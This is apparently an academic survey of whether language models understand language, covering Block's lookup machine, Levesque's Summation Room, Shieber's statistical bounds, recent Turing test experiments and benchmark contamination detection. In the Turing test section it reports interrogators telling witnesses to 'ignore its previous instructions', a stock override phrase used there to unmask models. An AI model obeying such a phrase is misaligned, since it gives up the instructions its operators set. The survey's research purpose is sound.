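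Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that too many things follow the rules for "and". An AND gate, a simple electronic component, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and the 1s may stand for a high voltage or a bright lamp. Such a pattern amounts to conjunction only if it joins statements, which can be true or false, and they deny that language models produce statements. The objection therefore depends on their wider case against models.

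A more independent worry about words like "clock" is that indefinitely many webs of words could be internally coherent, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues, and something outside the web has to make one of them fit our world. A model could draw every correct inference about clocks and schools from a web that was about something else.

The philosopher Robert Brandom, a leading inferentialist, also requires more of a speaker than correct inferences. In his view, to assert something is to take on a commitment and become accountable for it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this requirement against language models, arguing that accountability requires genuine agency. According to the paper, models avoid the grounding problem rather than solve it, by working with material that people have already grounded. A tester can check whether a model withdraws a claim when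 shown that it conflicts with another, but it is harder to find out whether the model had committed itself to the claim.

### Words borrowed from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen's case for reference, in which a student's false sentence about Peano is still about Peano, is externalist. Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head. Two older externalist theories explain in more detail how a model might borrow the meanings of its words.

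Gareth Evans thought that each name comes with a practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers deal with the bearer directly and can add to this information. Consumers only pick it up and use it, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". On this view, a language model is only a consumer of the names it uses. A behavioural test can help show that it has picked up the information, for instance by checking that it distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. But Evans also required speakers to intend to join in the practice, so counting a model as a consumer means dropping that part of his theory.

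Ruth Millikan's theory makes no such demand. She argues that words survive because speakers and hearers both gain from the way hearers respond to them, and that this history gives each word its function. A particular use has meaning if that history helps to explain why the word appeared. Ants that trace a sentence in the sand fail this condition because the match is a coincidence. A model that writes "clock" because countless people have used the word to talk about clocks seems to meet it. But so does a crude program that learns from human text and chooses each word by looking only at the previous one. One can answer that a large model has learned far more of what leads people to use a word when they do, but then the difference is one of degree, and performance becomes relevant again.

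An externalist, though, would generally investigate where a model's training text came from before looking at its scores. A model that wrongly places the clock in the library has still made a false statement about a clock. If a model has simply stored the leaked answer "the school" from a web page, its words may still refer to the school, much as the words in a photocopied book keep their meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this about a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, though not about language models. Contamination could therefore invalidate a test of competence without affecting whether the model's words refer.

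They also describe an imaginary language, English*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If everything else about the training text stayed the same, a model trained on English* would plausibly end up with the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that the outputs do not depend on meaning. An externalist can accept the example and say that the two models mean different things because their words have different histories. On either view, no test of the outputs could tell the models apart.

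Saul Kripke, whose account of names inspired much of this tradition, would not have accepted history alone as enough for reference. He held that borrowing a name's reference also takes an intention to use the name as others do. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I am no longer talking about the emperor when I use it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a problem about shared names for the view that a name refers to whoever is the main source of the information a system has linked with it. On that view, a model that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score may be talking about the boxer.

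*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts the externalist's appeal to history but finds it insufficient, because it does not explain how a model selects what suits the context from everything associated with a name. The paper adds that nobody can inspect another person's private link between a word and a thing. We credit people with reference because they draw distinctions, accept corrections and return to the same topic. A tester can look for all of these behaviours in a model, and the paper concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference.

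### What the speaker means to say

Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge what she said to be false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the sports equipment. They conclude that her intention decides what her word means. They extend the point to all language, since any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions. The intention need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal led her to say "bat".

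In their view, language models have nothing of the kind. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, many of which are fragments without meaning. "Bat" gets the same numerical code whether the text is about caves or cricket. The outputs seem meaningful because readers treat them as though a competent speaker had written them, and so supply "ersatz meaning".

If this is right, hardly any answer could count in a model's favour. If asked which kind of bat it meant, the model will say the animal, but that reply would mean no more than its earlier sentence did. Inconsistent answers might still count against it. Sita may choose different words on different days, but they will express the same belief. A model that chooses each token partly at random can give incompatible answers to the same question, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye take this as a sign that its words express no belief. Testers can easily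 measure such inconsistency.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that poor performance does not show that a capacity is missing. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they have said, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Cappelen and Dever also criticise the step from "it predicts text" to "it *just* predicts text", since a Van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil but is also a work of art.

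The claim about "bat" is the weakest part of the case against models. A model starts with the same vector for every occurrence of the word, but each layer of the network adjusts that vector to the surrounding words, so the animal and the equipment soon have different vectors. The model therefore has internal differences of the sort that could settle which bat is in question, though this does not show that the adjusted vectors are about bats, still less that they are intentions. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether those differences produce the word in the way that Sita's concept does. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a much less demanding intention would be enough, such as a general one to speak as one's community does, and they see no clear argument that models have it or that they cannot have it.

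### Understanding as the ability itself

The philosopher Michael Dummett imagined a Martian who had learned a human language, and a robot that behaved in the ways essential to a speaker. He thought we could credit either with implicit knowledge of what the language means, as justifiably as we credit a human speaker, however different their inner workings. Goldstein and Stanovsky cite the remark to support their functional definition of understanding, which requires only expert-level performance.

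Dummett's standard requires a robot to do everything essential to speaking a language, while the functional definition is applied to one task at a time. A model might answer reading-comprehension questions as well as any expert and still fall short of Dummett's standard, perhaps because it loses track of a long conversation.

The functional definition requires high scores, but researchers have not always been satisfied with them. Goldstein and Stanovsky give the example of SNLI, a benchmark for natural language inference, a task its designers had called fundamental to understanding language. Once scores levelled off near the top, fewer researchers tested models on SNLI and the field moved on, as it had earlier moved from chess to Go. Goldstein and Stanovsky suggest that language models could now be said to understand natural language inference. But the definition applies to the whole task,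 and SNLI is only a sample of it, so models with high scores may have mastered only the benchmark.

Ned Block objects that purely behavioural accounts ignore how a system arrives at its answers. It might look them up in a huge table or exploit some accidental pattern in the questions. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that their imaginary chatbot Z cannot be doing either, because any finite table would lack some answers and an accidental pattern would fail on some questions. This reply works for Z only because they stipulate that it never fails where people succeed. An actual model has passed only a limited number of tests, so it could still be doing either.

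| Theory | Evidence needed | Could a behavioural test supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A connection between the system's words and the things they are about | Partly: naming and sorting objects shows a working connection, but not what an internal state has the function of representing |
| Inferential role | Correct inferences that fit together across many statements | Largely, though not whether the system is committed to what it asserts |
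| Externalist and social | A history that links the system's words to a community's use of them | Mostly not, though answers can show that it has picked up what the community associates with a name |
| Intention-based | Internal states with the right content that bring about the words | No, though inconsistent answers may be weak evidence against |
| Functional | Performance at the required level across the whole task | Yes, as far as the items cover the task |

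## When stored answers can pass a test

One objection to purely behavioural accounts of understanding is that a system might look up its answers. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched this idea in 1956, and Ned Block set it out at length in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. Block described a machine that stores whole conversations and can talk sensibly about anything for an hour without working anything out. Nobody will ever build this machine, because it would need more storage than the universe could hold. But a benchmark has a fixed list of questions, and a program that has stored the answers works much as Block's machine does and fits easily on a laptop.

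### Block's machine

Block argued against the view that intelligence consists in behaviour alone, but first he improved it. Turing's test relies on a judge, who may be gullible or may be biased against a machine with an odd style. Block removed the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He called it a capacity because an intelligent person may be paralysed or may prefer to act stupid. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

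He then described a machine that fits the definition. A typist can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. The machine's builders would list all those in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. A more compact version stores a tree, in which each possible remark leads to a single reply and the possible next remarks branch off from that reply.

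This machine replies sensibly to everything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that point in the conversation. Block compared the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives out sensible replies that somebody else thought of. Unlike the person at the other end of a radio, who hears the questions, the programmers finished their work before the conversation began.

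Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he called psychologism. The view does not require other minds to work like ours, so Block would call Martians intelligent if they wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, however different their psychology. He also held that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, not its programmers'. He ruled out only systems that produce the behaviour by using a vast memory in place of thought.

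Block used a story about chess to answer the objection that he had changed the meaning of "intelligent", when we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He waits for the first grandmaster's opening move and plays it against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. He seems to be a genius until we learn his method, which he got from a comic book. We can stop admiring him without redefining "intelligent", because we already accept that a performance can mislead us when the intelligence behind it is someone else's.

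In a footnote, Block added that the machine is stupid because all it does is search a list, not strictly because it echoes people. If its tapes had come together by a cosmic accident, it would echo nobody and be just as stupid. Language models learn everything from other people's text, but on Block's account that alone does not put them in Jones's position. Whether they are in it depends on what they do with the text.

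The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that the machine is not intelligent but rejected Block's explanation. He argued that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. His argument requires a fault in the behaviour, and Block's description of the machine rules out most of the obvious ones. The machine still cannot respond once its hour is over, and it cannot discuss this morning's news, although Block suggested that the programmers could have it play a castaway who had heard no news for 25 years.

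For a tester, the question is whether a better test would expose the stored answers. If the machine's responses would eventually reveal that they are stored, the tester can find this out by asking more questions, as Ben-Yami's view would suggest. Within the hour that the list covers, however, only someone who knew how the machine worked could tell that it was looking up its answers.

Block knew that the list would be impossibly long. He cited an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the machine only had to be logically possible, since one conceivable exception refutes a definition. This is a fair answer to someone who defines intelligence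 as a capacity for sensible conversation, but someone testing an actual system can still object that no actual system works this way.

### The Summation Room

The computer scientist Hector Levesque developed that objection in 2009, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*. He was mainly arguing against Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Levesque thought everything depended on what was in the book, and that Searle had drawn attention away from it. Nobody knows what a rulebook for Chinese would look like, so Levesque replaced the Chinese Room with a simpler one.

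The Summation Room is a thought experiment about a person who cannot add. People outside pass him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to pass back the totals. He has a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. He turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and so on down the list until he reaches an entry with the total. He seems to the people outside to be adding, but he is only looking up the answer, just as if he had phoned a friend for it. He still would not be adding if he had memorised the book.

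Although each list of twenty numbers fits easily on a page, the book has (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, too many to store. Levesque put the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, well above the usual estimates, and even then every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ numbers. A book with 10²⁰ entries, which he thought was about the most that anyone could then store, would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a randomly chosen list.

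A different book, no bigger than a pamphlet, would also do the job. It contains a ten-by-ten table with the sum of every pair of single digits, along with four short procedures. With the first, the person looks up the sum of two digits in the table. The second uses the first to add a digit to a three-digit number, and the third repeats the second to total a column of twenty digits. With the fourth, the person works through the columns from right to left. If the rightmost column totals 93, the person writes 3 and carries 9. If the digits in the next column total 71, adding the 9 makes 80, so the person writes 0 and carries 8.

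Levesque argues that anyone who memorises the pamphlet has learnt to add. They may not realise it, since they can follow the procedures without connecting them with arithmetic or counting, and the pamphlet could use unfamiliar symbols. He compares them to someone who speaks French but doesn't know that he can speak Alice's first language, because he doesn't know that her first language is French.

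We credit people with addition when their method could easily extend to other cases. With perhaps one more page, the pamphlet would cover lists of any length. Both people rely on stored answers, since the pamphlet also contains a lookup table, and the amount stored does not by itself explain the difference. A person who adds in binary needs only four entries. At the other extreme, Levesque imagines a device that holds the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, about 10²⁰ entries. Someone who uses it repeatedly to total a list of twenty numbers is still adding, in base ten billion. But if the whole task were to add two ten-digit numbers, and the person got the answer from the device in one step, Levesque would not say that the person could add.

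Levesque thinks that once the table is too big to store, any method that produces the right totals is addition, however devious or bizarre, because it has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. He compares this with multiplication. The method children learn takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, while a method that Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962 takes about n^1.58. The two look quite different, but nobody denies that both are multiplication.

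### From sums to Chinese

Levesque then argues that if nobody can fake such sums, nobody can fake a long, unrestricted conversation in Chinese, because the relation between remarks and suitable replies is far more complicated. He admits that the argument is indirect and that we can only "wave our hands" about Chinese itself.

The argument is convincing against lookup tables. No table could store an answer to every possible message of 200 digits, and an unrestricted conversation allows at least as many possibilities. But unlike a sum, which has one right answer, a remark usually has many acceptable replies, some of them evasive. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist largely by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA could ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Levesque's example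 of an easy fake is a baseball fan who says nothing but "I love the Yankees!" He therefore limits his claim to conversations that are natural, cooperative, unrestricted and as long as necessary, and few tests of language models meet those conditions.

A more serious difficulty is that Searle's rulebook could contain real procedures for Chinese, like the pamphlet's procedures for addition, rather than a lookup table. Levesque's adder did not have to know that the marks on his paper stood for numbers, so a man who memorised the Chinese procedures would not have to know that one of his symbols stands for hamburgers. Levesque would say that the man knows Chinese without knowing that he does. Searle could accept this whole description and reply that this is the case he meant.

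They can both be partly right, because "knowing Chinese" can mean more than one thing. The Summation Room gives good reason to think that nobody could store competent use of a language in a table. It does not show that whoever has that competence also knows what the words refer to or experiences them as making sense. This difference doesn't show up with addition, because being able to add just means getting the totals by a general method.

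### How many questions are enough

Levesque's argument concerns a system that can handle every possible list, but a tester sees only some of them. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, tried to solve this problem in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepted that Block's machine was logically possible, so passing a test could never strictly prove intelligence, but he argued that a pass could come so close to a proof that the difference had no practical importance.

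He took the idea from theoretical computer science. In an interactive proof, one party checks another's claim by asking random questions and accepts a small risk of error that it can calculate. Suppose Peter claims that two complicated networks differ in structure, and Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one network, scrambles its labels and asks Peter which one it is. If the networks have the same structure, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right k times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after twenty rounds.

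Shieber applied similar reasoning to abilities. If 100 darts are thrown at random at a black board with a red patch, and 75 land on red, the patch very probably covers more than half of the board. The board represents all the questions a tester might ask, and the red patch represents those the system answers well. A system counts as having the ability if it can answer more than half of all the questions, and it passes if it gets more than 75 per cent of a random sample right. A false pass occurs when a system without the ability happens to get a sample with unusually many questions it can answer.

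A standard result about random samples, the Chernoff bound, limits how often this can happen:

P(false pass) < e^(−μδ²/2)

Here μ is the number of wrong answers to expect from a system right at the threshold, which is k/2 for k questions. The other quantity, δ, is the proportion by which the wrong answers have to fall short of that number for the system to pass. The pass mark allows k/4 wrong answers, half as many as expected, so δ = 1/2. Putting these in gives

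P(false pass) < e^(−k/16)

The chance of a false pass is below 1 in 518 for 100 questions, 1 in 140 million for 300, and 1 in 1.4 × 10²⁷ for 1,000. Shieber's paper gives 1 in 10¹⁰ for 300 questions, which doesn't match his formula. These are upper limits, and the true chances are much smaller. For example, a system that answers exactly half of all possible questions correctly will get 75 or more out of 100 about once in 3.5 million tests.

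The figures depend heavily on the gap between the threshold and the pass mark. If having the ability meant answering more than 70 per cent of all questions, and the pass mark stayed at 75 per cent, Shieber's general formula would give a bound of only about 1 in 65 for 1,000 questions. A tester needs many more questions to distinguish two fairly similar levels of ability than to distinguish competence from incompetence.

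The reasoning also requires a definite collection of questions to sample from. For the Summation Room, the collection is every list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and a computer can pick one at random. It is much less clear what it would mean to pick a remark at random from everything a person might say. Most random strings of words are nonsense, and human judges ask about what interests them. Shieber pointed out that judges can do better than random sampling by following up suspicious answers. But they can also do worse if they all ask the same few things.

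### How long a table could keep talking

A tester with good evidence that a system can handle most possible conversations of a given length still has to ask whether the system could do so from memory. A system that stores its answers needs storage in proportion to the number of questions it covers. To cover even a fixed fraction of all conversations of a given length, it needs storage that grows exponentially with that length. Shieber calculated the conversation length at which such a system would run out of storage.

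Shieber started from the smallest region that could conceivably hold one bit of information, about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits in a cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected us has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he generously rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each further character roughly doubles the number of plausible conversations. The table therefore runs out after about log₂ 10²⁰⁰ characters, or roughly 670, which is about 140 words and less than a minute of talk. If his estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the table would last for about 800 words, still less than five minutes of talk.

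A table that filled the universe would also be too slow, since a signal would take billions of years to cross it. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber allowed for the time signals need to reach the stored answers, which cut the limit on the length of the exchange from about 37 seconds to 27. A stricter physical bound on storage, based on a region's surface area instead of its volume, reduced it to 18. For a sphere with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, he calculated 5.6 seconds. In a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he concluded that a machine relying on memory alone would run out of replies within seconds, and that such a short exchange does not deserve to be called a Turing test.

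Block suggested that his machine might be physically possible, since matter in some part of the universe may be infinitely divisible and the tapes might then fit inside a human head. Shieber answered that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides. That seems to settle the physical question, but it doesn't affect Block's point about the definition of intelligence.

Block also suggested that a more practical machine might manage with a fairly small number of stored trees and a set of tricks like ELIZA's. People in long conversations get bored, lose track and change the subject, so a machine that has to do only as well as an ordinary person doesn't need a perfect reply to everything. Shieber's limits don't rule out such a hybrid, since they apply to machines that store a reply for every conversation they can handle.

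### Why the questions must be random and secret

Shieber's calculation assumes that the tester draws the questions at random and that the system does not know them in advance. If Peter can see how Victoria's coin lands, he will name the right network every time, whether or not the networks differ. The same happens if Victoria asks only questions she knows he has prepared for. Shieber compares this to a "cooked demo", in which a programmer shows off a system with questions it was built to handle. The transcript looks like that of a fair test, so it will impress an outsider who doesn't know how the tester chose the questions. Someone who reads a model's published benchmark score is in much the same position.

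A system can also get its answers from someone else during the test. Shieber wrote a six-line program that passes two simultaneous Turing tests by relaying messages between the judges, as Jones relayed moves between the grandmasters. Each judge gets sensible replies because the other judge writes them.

Suppose that a tester draws 1,000 lists at random for the Summation Room and posts them online with their totals. Someone who wants to pass now needs a table of only 1,000 entries instead of a book with 10²⁰⁰. Each entry has 200 digits of question and at most 12 of answer, so the table comes to about 212,000 digits, roughly the length of a short paperback. With it, he will get every total right without being able to add. The bound of 1 in 1.4 × 10²⁷ doesn't prevent this, because it only limits the chance that an incompetent candidate passes by luck. Adding more questions hardly helps either.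 Doubling their number squares the bound, to something like 1 in 10⁵⁴, but only doubles the size of the table he needs.

The same is true of real benchmarks. Two bits are enough to record which of four options is right, so the answers to all of MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions take up about 4 kilobytes, plus the space needed to recognise the questions. Once a benchmark is public, a table of only its answers can get full marks on it, even though, as Goldstein and Stanovsky point out, any finite table would lack some answers.

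Even a partial leak can let a model pass. If a model can answer half of all possible questions and has stored the answers to the half of the test that leaked, it will get the leaked half right and, on average, half of the rest, for a score of 75 per cent. That reaches Shieber's pass mark, although the model's ability only just meets his threshold. Asking more questions from the same half-leaked collection will not lower its score.

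Secrecy and random choice guard against different mistakes. If the tester publishes the questions, a high score may show only that the candidate has stored the answers, even if the questions were drawn fairly. A high score on secret questions that are all about restaurants may be sound evidence of ability, but only with stories about restaurants. Contamination is a failure of secrecy, and it makes Block's machine, which could not otherwise exist, easy for any programmer to write.

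A language model may well combine a table of stored answers with procedures for working out others, like the person with the pamphlet, who has stored 100 sums and works out the rest. It could have picked up "the school" from a web page with the question about the Vargas' clock and still be able to follow a different object through a different story. A tester who inferred that ability from the leaked item would be right, but for a bad reason. Once an item has leaked, a right answer to it is no longer good evidence either way about the model's ability, so the tester needs other items that the model has not seen.

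### A test with fresh questions

One way to keep questions secret is to write them only once the test begins, as in a Turing test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment that closely followed Turing's design. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each round, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, on a split screen. After five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

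The machines were GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and a version of ELIZA. All three language models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, and some background information, including news from after their training. (Block had suggested that his programmers could update their machine in this way.) In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The percentages below show how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

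| Machine | Both groups | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

If interrogators could not tell the witnesses apart, they would pick the machine as the human half the time. With the persona, interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 over the real human significantly more often than that. Only the Prolific workers did so for LLaMa. ELIZA was included to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent, and they mostly could.

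Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 along with LLaMa. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes 396 of these longer games with 205 people and a median of 22 messages per conversation, nearly three times as many as in the five-minute games. UC San Diego's own account, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, confirms that models also passed as human in the longer conversations.

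LLaMa-3.1-405B could not have produced these results by looking up replies in a table of every possible conversation, because it is too small to store one. Its 405 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, hold about 6.5 trillion bits. By Shieber's calculation, a table of that size could cover every possible conversation only up to about 43 characters, or eight or nine words, but the median conversation in the five-minute games had eight messages.

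These results do not rule out something like Block's hybrid, which has many stored phrases and a good way of fitting them together. In 61 per cent of games, interrogators made small talk, asking about things like the witness's day or job, rather than picking remarks at random from everything they could have said. Training text is full of replies to small talk. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random keystrokes, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried this and those who did may simply have been better at the game. ELIZA's low score shows that a small set of tricks was not enough, but nobody knows how large a set would have been enough.

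The persona's effect makes it even harder to treat the result as a sign of understanding. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36 to 73 per cent when the researchers told it what sort of person to play, but advice about slang is unlikely to have doubled its grasp of English. Without that advice, its results were not significantly better than ELIZA's, even though, unlike ELIZA, it could answer questions on almost any subject. The interrogators mostly judged other qualities, and tended to explain their choices by the witness's style or by how smoothly the conversation went. One picked a witness because it had made a mistake. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. Bergen himself thinks that the test now increasingly measures how humanlike a system is.

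Live conversation removes the need to keep questions secret, but the interrogators choose the questions and may not ask about what the tester wants to know. An interrogator who made up a story about a clock and asked where the clock ended up would learn more about comprehension in one minute than most of these interrogators did in five.

New questions also stop being new once they are published. Jones and Bergen published their full transcripts, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has turned 557 pairs of those conversations into a fixed benchmark, in which language models act as the interrogator and identify the human witness. All the correct answers could be stored in a table of 557 bits.

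## How test items get into training data and how this is detected

Test items can enter training data from many sources besides the benchmark's own web page, and the methods for detecting them depend on whether testers can search that data.

### Routes into the training data

Test items enter training data most directly when a developer's crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, picks up the benchmark's own files. Leaving those files out does not solve the problem. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) point out in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* that people write blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that keep an item's structure. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that a new benchmark soon turns up in other repositories, on forums and inside larger datasets that reuse it. Some answers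 were online before the benchmark existed. The programming benchmark SWE-bench takes its items from problems reported in public software projects, whose own pages hold the solutions.

People may also reword an item before it enters the training data, by paraphrasing it on a forum or translating it for a class. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) counts both rewordings and exact copies as contamination. It also counts training on other items from the same source, such as a random half of a benchmark before a test on the other half. This definition is broad, because many benchmarks include a training portion that developers are free to use. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model OLMo 2 was trained on the training portion of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its developers held back the test problems, but the model had trained on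 thousands of similar ones.

Test items can also enter the training data during post-training. Some of the questions that developers collect for this stage come from benchmarks or closely resemble benchmark questions. Developers also use distillation, which means training one model on text from another. If the older model has memorized the item about the Varga family's clock, it may write out the story and the answer, and the newer model is then trained on them even though its developer never used the benchmark. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that even benchmarks behind access controls can leak this way. Some developers may also train on test items deliberately, because a high leaderboard rank brings publicity.

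### Searching open training data

If the training text is public, a tester can search it for the items. The usual method compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. For runs of 13, the statistic is

η = (number of the item's 13-grams that occur in the training text) / (number of 13-grams in the item)

Shi and colleagues needed texts that were not in OLMo 2's training data, so they accepted only those with η below 20 per cent. The threshold for MIMIR, an earlier collection, was 80 per cent.

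The story about the clock has 39 words and therefore 39 − 13 + 1 = 27 overlapping 13-grams. If a training page contains the story word for word, all 27 match and η is 100 per cent. If the page has "July" instead of "June" and "road" instead of "street", every 13-gram that includes either word fails to match. Only the two that begin "to the school" and "the school it was" still match, so η falls to 2/27, or about 7 per cent. By Shi and colleagues' rule the story then counts as unseen, although the page reveals the answer. Changing "the family asked" to "the owners asked" as well would reduce η to zero, and η would also be zero for a translation. Singh (2026) notes in *LeakScale* that exact matching misses paraphrases and translations in general.

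High overlap can also be misleading, because a reading passage from an encyclopedia will match the training data even if its questions and answers appear nowhere in it. Al-Lawati and colleagues recall that OpenAI flagged over 90 per cent of the examples in some benchmarks when it checked GPT-3 in 2020, and that the figure for Llama 2 on MMLU in 2023 was over 16 per cent. These overlap rates don't measure how many answers the models had learnt.

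A tester can catch rewordings by comparing meanings instead of strings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. Changing June to July should barely move the story's vector. Developers already use embeddings to clean training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes D4, a method that uses them to remove documents that nearly repeat one another. But the version of the story with the buildings swapped also lies close to the original, and its answer is different, so a person or another model has to read the candidates the search finds. The search also requires access to the training data. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) discusses the LLM Decontaminator, a tool for finding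 rephrased items, which has the same requirement.

### Guessing from token probabilities

With a closed model, testers have to infer the training data from the model's behaviour. Membership inference tries to do this for one text at a time. The tester needs the text and the probability P that the model gives to each of its tokens. The simplest statistic is the loss, the average of −log P over the tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text. But a bland, predictable sentence has a low loss even if the model was not trained on it. One correction, Zlib, divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression. Another, Min-K% from 2023, averages over only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities.

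Researchers rate these methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. Early results looked good partly because of how researchers had chosen the texts. WikiMIA, a 2023 collection, compared Wikipedia material from before 2017 with material from after 2023. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that when the two sets come from different periods, a classifier can tell them apart without using the language model. When Duan and colleagues took seen and unseen texts from the same source, the methods did barely better than chance.

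Shi and colleagues matched their seen and unseen texts for length and wording and, where possible, for date and quality. They tried 18 methods on OLMo 2. Zlib had the highest AUC, 0.68, although it is one of the oldest and simplest methods. Min-K% got 0.66, and two methods that question the model about the text got 0.49.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was an exception. The better methods averaged 0.88 on it and came close to 1 with the largest models. Most benchmarks are more like GSM8K than like ordinary web pages, so membership inference may work better on them than the averages suggest. But Shi and colleagues knew which GSM8K problems were in OLMo 2's training data, and an auditor of a closed model has no such list. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) also found that membership inference often flags examples that were not in the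 training data but resemble ones that were.

Weak evidence about single items can add up over a whole benchmark. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three benchmark-level methods on 25 models, and the methods were correct in 201 of 335 cases. One method compares the benchmark with similar items that the model cannot have seen. When such items were available, it was correct in 28 of 32 trials on Pythia, a family of research models, but it raised false alarms when the two sets of items differed in style. Another method, CoDeC, places one benchmark item before another and checks whether this makes the model less confident about the second. In the Pythia trials, it flagged every dataset, whether or not the model had trained on it.

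An audit that finds nothing may simply have been too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest contaminated share of a benchmark, α, that an audit should catch four times in five if it may raise a false alarm one time in twenty:

α ≈ 2.49 / (e√m)

Here m is the number of items, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. With e = 0.5, an audit of 1,000 items can detect contamination if about 16 per cent of them are contaminated, and an audit of 100 can detect it if about 50 per cent are. These figures are rough because the formula was unreliable for small audits in Shihab and colleagues' own experiments.

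### Reasoning models

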